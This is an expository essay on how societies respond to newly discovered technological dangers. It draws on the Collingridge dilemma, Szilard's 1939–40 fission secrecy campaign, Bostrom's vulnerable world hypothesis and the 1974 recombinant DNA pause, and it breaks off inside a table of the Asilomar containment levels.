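# Responding to a technology whose dangers were unforeseen five years earlier

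## The problem of responding after a danger is discovered

Governments, companies and scientific communities sometimes discover that a technology can cause severe harm in a way almost nobody had considered a few years earlier. Nuclear fission in 1939 is one example, and AI models that can break into computer networks are a recent one. The timing is a problem because other people may already have the knowledge, own the product or depend on it.

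Once a danger is discovered, the problem is to determine who can still do what about it, and for how long. Suppose a laboratory shows this year that a technique that worried nobody five years ago gives its users a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. The laboratory can withhold the details of its method, but this helps only until somebody else works them out. A funding agency can stop funding similar work, which matters only while the work needs that agency's money. A regulator can step in if a statute already covers the technique. If none does, a legislature can pass one, perhaps years later. If the technique is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, all of them must also consider which beneficial uses a restriction would prevent.

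### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing that they exist or will exist, and being able to change the technology to avoid them. Collingridge thought that people seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. Early on, they can change the technology easily but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

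The Collingridge dilemma combines a lack of information early in a technology's life with a lack of power to change it later. Collingridge illustrated both problems with the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but the design and use of cars had become hard to change.

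Collingridge described the information half of his dilemma as a problem of ignorance rather than risk. A decision-maker who faces risk can list the possible outcomes and attach probabilities to them, but one who faces a new technology, in his view, cannot even complete the list. Croy thinks this goes too far. Nobody could foresee all the effects of the electric car in 1990, but people could forecast them much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. For most technologies, foresight lies somewhere between total ignorance and what people know in hindsight. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge never defines "early" and "late" very precisely.

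The historical record is also evidence against the most pessimistic view. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many risks that industrial countries brought under control. Often the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits compounds that chemists understand. Most of the slow, bitter cases arose when scientists identified a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used, as when researchers traced photochemical smog to car exhaust in 1950s Los Angeles. Sincere scientific doubt about the mechanism then mixed with advocacy by firms that stood to lose. According to the article, a new mechanism should predict delay better than a new technology does. A danger that almost nobody foresaw five years earlier will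 often involve a new mechanism, which makes a delayed response more likely.

Writers on AI still use the Collingridge dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a 600-page book on the global governance of AI, applies it to the question of when to act. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. It points to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. His remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse.

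### The window and the response time

If knowledge comes by degrees and control drains away by degrees, there may be a period in which people know enough to act and can still act to some effect. The window for response is the time between recognition of a danger and the point after which the available measures no longer prevent most of the harm. The response time is the time it takes to verify the danger, decide what to do and put the measure into effect. A response can work only if

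verification time + decision time + implementation time < window for response.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since a prompt response can still be the wrong one. The idea behind the condition is close to Collingridge's view, as Croy reports it, that a system is easy to control when people can respond to an error quickly and lose little in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger is discovered and a response must take effect within 24 months. Scientists need 6 months to verify the danger, a legislature needs 10 months to pass a law, and an agency needs 12 months to put the law into effect. The response takes 28 months in total, so it is four months late. If existing law already gives a minister the power to act, and the minister can decide in 2 months, the total falls to 20 months and the response is four months early. But if verification takes 12 months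 instead of 6, the total rises to 26 months, and the response is late even with that power in place.

Ten months would be quick for many real agencies. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took to develop and issue its standards between 1981 and 2010. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years and averaged more than seven years. The agency could act faster by issuing an emergency temporary standard, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the evidence the law requires too difficult to compile. An emergency power speeds up a decision only if officials can meet its conditions with the evidence they are likely to have at the time.

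In 1984 the US Congress gave the Attorney General an emergency power to place a substance temporarily in Schedule I, the most restrictive class of controlled drugs, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Officials must consider three factors before using it, rather than the eight required for permanent scheduling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). The Drug Enforcement Administration (2017) gave notice on 29 December 2017 that it would use the power against a whole family of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, and the order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. Congress had to extend the temporary order ten times before it placed the family in Schedule I permanently on 16 July 2025 (the date given in the agency's September 2025 rule).

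It is harder to say what the fast order achieved. The Congressional Research Service reports that auditors found prosecutors had applied it in only a small number of cases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. It also reports that the number of people sentenced for trafficking in fentanyl itself, which the law already controlled, rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. The order may have deterred chemists from making new variants, or it may have missed the main trade.

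Putting a law into effect can take up the whole window for responding. The European Union's AI Act began to enter into force in August 2024. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models started in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the authority to demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that for the year in between, companies had duties under the Act but the European Commission could neither investigate nor fine them. The two years from the start of the law to its enforcement equal the entire window in the illustrative example.

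The sum also leaves out the time before anyone recognises the danger. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other physical machines, distinguishes between when a technology is deployed, when its effects become visible and when institutions respond. In its example, employment, earlier automation replaced whole jobs or stages of production, whereas these machines take over tasks within jobs, which officials find harder to see. Late recognition leaves less time to respond, even though the response takes just as long.

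The window for responding to a danger closes when too few useful measures remain to prevent most of the harm. Nobody knows how long the window will last while it is open, so officials can only compare estimates. If they save time by verifying less, they run a greater risk of acting on a false alarm, a warning of a danger that proves absent or much smaller than feared. Measures against the same danger also stop working at different times. Secrecy about a method stops working once somebody publishes it, while control of a scarce material that the method requires may go on working for decades. Each measure has its own point of no return, after which it can no longer work without unacceptable drawbacks.

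### Three ways a window closes

A laboratory can keep a method to itself only until others publish or rediscover it, and rivals who learn only that something works already know where to look. Once knowledge has spread, nobody can recall it. Fentanyl is a small-scale example. Chemists who understood the molecule could alter it slightly to make a variant that was not on the list of banned substances, and the Drug Enforcement Administration struggled to keep up while it listed variants one at a time. In 2018 it therefore issued an order that defined the banned family by chemical structure.

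A ban on new sales does not remove the products people already own. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up, and old cars keep running for years after the rules for new ones change. Physical goods take time to make and ship, but copies of a computer file can spread beyond anyone's control within a day. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls this the "barn door" problem, because a plan to reverse a decision later has little value once the technology has spread.

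**Dependence and vested interests grow**, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many others. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes one way this happens, which Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast rising demand and build generously in case the forecast is right. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. Large installations with long lead times and specialised infrastructure worsen the problem because they are slow and expensive to alter if building them turns out to be a mistake.

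Interests also slow efforts to confirm a danger. Genus and Stirling recall the case of lead in the environment, where regulators based their threshold for safe exposure on the work of one dominant expert of the 1930s. The threshold turned out to be wrong, and such an error can go unchallenged for a long time when one expert dominates a field. Competition has a similar effect on decisions, since rivals put their effort into pursuing the same course faster. Shen's *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* extends the point to states, which seek relative advantage by making AI rules that serve strategic aims, and learn less from one another's regulation. As a result, according to Just Security's article, those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

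Some of these processes are easier to undo than others. A good substitute can end dependence on a technology, though switching costs money. Owners can sometimes hand in or destroy stocks, but knowledge of the technology remains. Growth sometimes helps the advocates of regulation. For familiar kinds of pollution, *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they often lose at first and win later, because the damage becomes harder to dispute as the industry grows and engineers show that cleaner methods work. When the harm is sudden or irreversible, however, regulation that follows this pattern comes too late.

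### From an idea to an irrevocable release

People's options for responding depend a good deal on how far the technology has developed when they recognise the danger. While the technology is still only an idea, the evidence of danger is at its weakest, but very few people need persuading. Funders can decline to pay for the work, and researchers can agree to a moratorium, or temporary halt. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts risks from research among those that societies have handled relatively well, because public agencies attach conditions to their money and researchers form small, close-knit networks.

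Once somebody has demonstrated a dangerous technology, the danger becomes much easier to verify, but the technology also becomes much easier to copy. For a short while there may be good evidence and few copies, which makes this a good time to act if anybody is ready.

Deployment means putting a technology into use while its maker can still change or withdraw it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can block a type of request or switch the model off, and a government that wants either done need only approach that company. Meanwhile, customers build the product into their work and begin to depend on it.

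After an irrevocable release, no such company exists. Examples include the release of an organism that reproduces in the wild, or of an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, alter and run. Withdrawal is impossible, so governments have to rely on defences such as vaccines, repaired software and controls on some other ingredient that an attacker would need. A theft or leak can also turn a demonstration into an irrevocable release overnight, skipping the deployment stage.

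### The choice of cases

The cases in the following sections run from 1939 to 2026. Historical accounts or documents establish when specialists recognised each danger, what people then decided, and what resulted. The technologies were at different stages of development when the dangers were recognised. Industry had used CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, for decades before chemists found that they threaten the ozone layer, while mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, do not yet exist.

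Well-known cases cannot be used to estimate how often responses succeed, because people write histories of dangers that led to a bomb, a treaty or a scandal and forget warnings that came to nothing within a month. A good outcome may also be due to luck rather than a sound response. Before new particle colliders opened on Long Island and near Geneva, a few experts thought the possibility that the collisions might destroy the Earth was serious enough to need a formal assessment. The assessments reassured most specialists, the machines ran, and nothing happened. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows that this may have been either responsible risk management or "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky".

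## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940, and the attempt to keep it secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, worried about nuclear explosives more than five years before anyone knew of a process that could produce them. When chemists in Berlin discovered fission, he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about it. He narrowly failed in the spring of 1939 but largely succeeded within the United States in the summer of 1940. The episode is a good test of what foresight can achieve, because few people have had so long to think about a danger in advance.

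### A chain reaction without a mechanism, 1933 to 1938

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, an uncharged particle in the atomic nucleus, only the year before. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that, while crossing a road, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

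Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the idea to become public. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a British patent on the chain reaction. He assigned it to the Admiralty, because a patent could stay secret only if the government owned it. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late". According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews, the response was cool. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to profit from his patents, and found secrecy alien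 to science.

The sceptics had a good case. Szilard did not know of any element that behaved as he needed. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that no experiment supported the patent's speculations and that many of them were wrong. Szilard pictured atoms giving off a neutron or two and, like nearly everyone else, did not imagine a nucleus breaking in half. He wanted £2,000 to test the elements one by one but could not raise it. After some disappointing experiments with the metal indium, he gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

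That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, working in Sweden and Denmark, explained what had happened. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

### Why the number of neutrons mattered

In fission, a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, which breaks into two large fragments and releases energy. One fission releases far too little energy to be useful. To get power or an explosion, each fission has to cause at least one more, which depends on how many neutrons it releases.

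Call the average number of neutrons released per fission *ν*, and the fraction of them that go on to split another nucleus *f*. The rest escape or are lost to nuclei that absorb them without splitting. Each fission then leads on average to

*k* = *ν* × *f*

further fissions. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. When *k* is 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to about five after 50 generations. When *k* is 2, a single fission becomes about a thousand million million over the same number of generations.

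The fraction *f* depends partly on engineering, but *ν* is fixed by nature. A reaction grows only if *f* is greater than 1/*ν*. In March 1939, physicists at Columbia University in New York estimated that *ν* was about two, so at least half the neutrons would have to cause another fission. According to Weart, this made a chain reaction look barely possible. A French group soon estimated that *ν* was between three and four, and at 3.5 the required fraction falls to 29 per cent. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

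### The campaign and the French refusal

Szilard wanted to warn the two people he thought most likely to have the same idea: Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia as a refugee from Fascist Italy, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. But a fever kept Szilard in bed for about a week. By the time he recovered, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had talked about it at a private meeting in Washington.

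Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and called it remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it is the chance of dying. In Szilard's view, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

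On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that bombs might be possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and Joliot-Curie's team concluded that the plan had lapsed. In mid-March they published a paper in *Nature* showing that fission releases neutrons.

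The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. When news of the French paper arrived, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also thought Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join them, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs.

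On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promptly promised support, as did a group in Washington that had been working on fission. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that important results would stay secret. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate, which left only the French to agree.

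On 7 April, 64 days after Szilard's first letter to Paris, Joliot-Curie cabled his final refusal, saying that his opinion was "to publish now". The same day his group sent *Nature* a paper estimating the number of neutrons, which appeared on 22 April. Weart traces the official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and possibly the Soviet one, to that paper. In Britain, George Thomson warned the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the Ministry of Education and two other scientists wrote jointly to the War Office.

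The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues also thought that reactors would come much sooner than bombs, and they feared losing both credit and research money if somebody else published first. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group backed the pact, and they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. A mistaken American press release had also convinced them that the main facts were already leaking. Even if every laboratory honored the pact, they doubted that privately circulated papers could be kept from Germany.

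A voluntary agreement of this kind fails if one member breaks it, because anyone can read a published article, including the people the agreement was meant to keep it from. If six laboratories each have an independent 90 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all six do is only 53 per cent. In practice their choices are not independent. A laboratory that suspects another will publish has a reason to publish first, since by staying silent it would lose credit without keeping the secret.

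Secrecy can break down even when the suspicion of a leak is mistaken. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to settle the dispute at Columbia, decided in favour of publication partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, and took this as proof that the secret was out. In fact the man had heard them from Szilard and had promised to keep quiet.

It is hard to say how long French silence would have delayed other scientists, but some months seems plausible. The agreement needed to hold for only about five months, because scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission anyway after war broke out in September 1939. Few laboratories could have made the measurement, but the discovery of fission was public and many physicists were thinking about chain reactions. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, later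 judged that if the Germans had hidden fission itself, the Americans would have found it within a few weeks.

### The Einstein letter and the controls of 1940

After the neutron count appeared in print, Szilard turned to governments. By July 1939 his calculations suggested that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction. He and his friend Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They went to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, hoping he would warn the Belgians not to sell it. Alexander Sachs, an economist with contacts in the White House, persuaded Szilard to write to President Franklin Roosevelt instead. Einstein signed the letter, dated 2 August, and Sachs took it to Roosevelt in October.

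Einstein's letter led first to a small advisory committee, although the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) gives the familiar account that it led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. At the committee's meeting on 21 October, the army's representative, a colonel, said that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself and that morale wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps Congress could cut the army's budget. The colonel then agreed to the $2,000 that the physicists wanted for graphite. The committee provided $6,000, but not until the spring of 1940. Szilard found it incredible that for most of a year no American experiment had tested whether ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

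*A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) argues that the letter made little difference to when the United States built the bomb. By early 1941 the committee had failed to convince the government's senior scientists that a bomb was worth attempting. A similar British committee had concluded that a bomb was much easier to build than the Americans thought. Britain sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to explain this, and he helped persuade Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. Bush took over the work from the committee and sped it up. The full bomb programme began in late 1942, about three years after Roosevelt received the letter.

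Secrecy contributed to the delay. The chemist Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needed, had orders not to discuss this work with Fermi or Szilard. Szilard blamed this rule when the Americans failed to see for themselves that a bomb was feasible.

Szilard had also asked the committee to arrange secrecy about fission research. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and the government did nothing. By then Szilard had withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a promising material for reactors. This time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. In May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors would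 produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission.

In June the *Physical Review* published work from Berkeley on the first step in making that element. The Berkeley physicists had not noticed the connection with fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just become chairman of the National Research Council's subcommittee on uranium publications. Without waiting for instructions, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled the publication of all American fission research.

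The plan of 1940 required much less of individual laboratories. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors, so Breit did not need a separate promise from each research group. He also told the editors he expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, which would protect the authors' claims to priority. The war also made physicists more willing to cooperate. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but German troops were now chasing the defeated French army. Biologists have since agreed to voluntary pauses in research without the pressure of war.

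It is less clear that the withheld papers would have helped Germany. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. German physicists concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) weaken this argument in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They find that Germany lacked the raw material to make sufficiently pure graphite, and that its army's decision to give up on carbon was a reasonable response to shortages and the demands of the war. If this is right, Fermi's measurement might have encouraged German physicists, but they would still have lacked graphite that was pure enough.

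### What five years of private foresight bought

Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, to find out whether he had predicted a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard made several important predictions that came true, including that a chain reaction was possible and could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones. His patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military. His later efforts led physicists to withhold many sensitive results, which probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. But this may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. The Einstein letter led to the first government committee,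 which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

Wellerstein agrees about the patent and the committee, though he puts more weight on the institutions that grew out of the secrecy campaign. He told Grace that Szilard's most important role was to make physicists think concretely about security. Scientists began the publication reviews of 1940 expecting them to be temporary, but the reviews gradually turned into civilian government secrecy and then, under the army, into military secrecy. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's later book, also starts with the physicists' scheme. It notes that Morland, a writer with no security clearance, later worked out the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and that the government eventually dropped its case against him.

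The five years gave Szilard very little technical insight. Fermi reached the same idea while Szilard was ill. But the years did help Szilard plan. He had worked out the essentials of his secrecy scheme in 1935, so he could start recruiting people within weeks of hearing about fission. Without him, the papers on carbon and plutonium would probably have appeared in 1940.

Szilard had much less success in getting other people to respond faster. Nobody could make the measurement needed for verification until fission was known, and the people who had to make the decision had not spent five years worrying about the problem. Wellerstein thinks officials in 1934 could reasonably have taken Szilard for a crank. Szilard might have used the early years better by winning over one or two scientists of Fermi's standing, although it is hard to see how he could have done so without a plausible mechanism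 to show them.

The foresight did not prevent the weapon either. Szilard wanted to keep a bomb from Hitler, so once secrecy had failed, he helped the United States try to build one first. In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he wrote a memorandum to warn Roosevelt of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before it reached him.

### If a bomb had been easy to make

Szilard had time for failed pacts and slow committees because a bomb was so hard to build. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) asks what would have happened if it had been easy. In its "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This is physically impossible, but nobody in 1933 could have been sure of that.

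Szilard would probably begin, as he actually did, by asking colleagues to keep quiet. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. Even if they all agreed, physics would keep advancing, and a bright student could soon work out the method.

If he then convinced the American government, it could ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but it would have to keep the reason from the public. It would have to close university departments and dismiss many of their staff, who would wonder why. Some would guess correctly, and a few of those would talk, to impress their friends or because they opposed the ban. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway.

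The remaining option is to control the materials. Civilisation cannot do without metal, so a government would have to restrict glass and sources of electricity. Bostrom expects people to accept this only after explosions have destroyed several cities. Even then, pieces of glass would lie everywhere and some people would hide their batteries. Enforcement would require informers, constant police raids and savage punishments. He considers this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb. The survivors would still remember how to make one, or their descendants would rediscover how.

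Bostrom uses the story to introduce a more general claim, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone abhors, the world cannot reliably solve problems of global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15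 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks a general defence against black balls would need far more effective policing and stronger global governance. For the easy-nukes kind of danger, that means real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, which in some scenarios would have to be running before the invention appeared.

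The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government, which deserve as much imaginative effort as the benefits. He also doubts the popular belief that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to do great damage, because he has seen no data showing this trend. He fears that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law".

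The lack of a trend is weaker evidence than it looks, since a black ball would depart suddenly from any trend, and nobody could have predicted fission from the record of earlier explosives. The objection about the harms of surveillance is harder to answer, because surveillance on that scale would give whoever ran it enormous power from the first day, to guard against a danger that might never appear. Hanson suggests making governments more capable in general, so that people can have more of the benefits of governance without its drawbacks.

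The physicist Michael Nielsen is more sympathetic in his working notes, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He points out that the real bomb would also sound absurd to anyone who did not know the physics. He finds little reassurance in the argument that a really easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance, because combinations arise at random in nature, whereas people who understand a subject can search for the dangerous ones. To show how ignorance could hide such a danger, he imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, whose inhabitants have never seen fire until a chemist learns how to start one that could burn across the whole surface.

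Nielsen formulates an alternative to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under present institutions. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life. He now doubts that scientists should pursue basic research openly and aggressively for ever, but does not know what principle should replace it.

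### The scarce material

Bostrom writes that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". The main difficulty was making several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Nielsen estimates that the energy released by a bomb equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, but the material was expensive to make. Bush expected the bomb programme to cost $400 million, and it cost $2 billion. The British committee that thought America could build a bomb thought the job too hard for Britain.

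Secrecy gained far less time. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom cites a historian who judged that the Soviet Union would have succeeded without them within another year or two. Bush had told President Harry Truman in September 1945 that the real secret was in the details of construction and manufacture, and that the science would spread.

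After April 1939, the neutron count could no longer be kept secret. Controlling the material, which Szilard and Wigner first had in mind when they considered writing to Belgium, was still useful eighty years later. When Bostrom published his paper in 2019, nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one, which he credits partly to treaties. But those treaties restrict a substance that is difficult to make, and no treaty could have restricted glass and batteries in the same way if those had been enough to make a bomb.

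## Two voluntary pauses in biology, on recombinant DNA and on genome-edited babies

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published their fears about certain genetic experiments and asked researchers throughout the world to stop doing them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, although Szilard had wanted physicists to carry on working and keep quiet about it. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that nobody should yet use gene editing to make a baby, but three years later a scientist announced that he had done it.

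### The call for a pause, 1973 to 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them together. A bacterium that receives the new DNA can copy it and may start producing something it never made before, such as human insulin.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from bacteria. The virus could cause tumours in animals, and in about 1972 Berg gave up a plan to put its DNA into living bacteria. Other researchers soon made such experiments much easier. In June 1973 scientists at a Gordon Conference, a small specialist meeting in New Hampshire, discussed whether the new methods might accidentally produce something dangerous. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for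 the US Congress, notes that the scientists' concern rested on conjecture.

The committee had a practical reason to hurry. Laboratories that wanted to try the technique needed plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, and were writing to the few people who had them. According to Time, Berg was shocked that some of these laboratories planned the same experiment he had given up.

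The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium was *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, so the new DNA might spread among people and perhaps cause cancer. The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

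The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists were therefore giving up a short list of experiments for what looked like less than a year, and could go on with most of their work. NIH set up its committee in October.

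Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories, so that judgement rests on the lack of any known breach. But cheating would have been risky, because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the method, had signed the letter, and other researchers depended on them and their colleagues for materials. Most researchers also depended on NIH for money.

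### Matching containment to risk

On 24 February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. In *Money and murder*, Cobb (2025) counts 16 journalists among them.

The scientists disagreed sharply about the danger. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, had warned before the meeting that accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious". James Watson, who had signed the letter the year before, called out that nobody could measure the risks. He wanted everyone to get on with their experiments (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Lawyers at the meeting warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, less well-informed outsiders would step in, according to Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers (Michigan Public, 2025).

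The conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory; lab coats; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
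| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards; bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory | Putting random fragments of mammalian DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread | Extending the drug resistance of the most virulent human pathogens |

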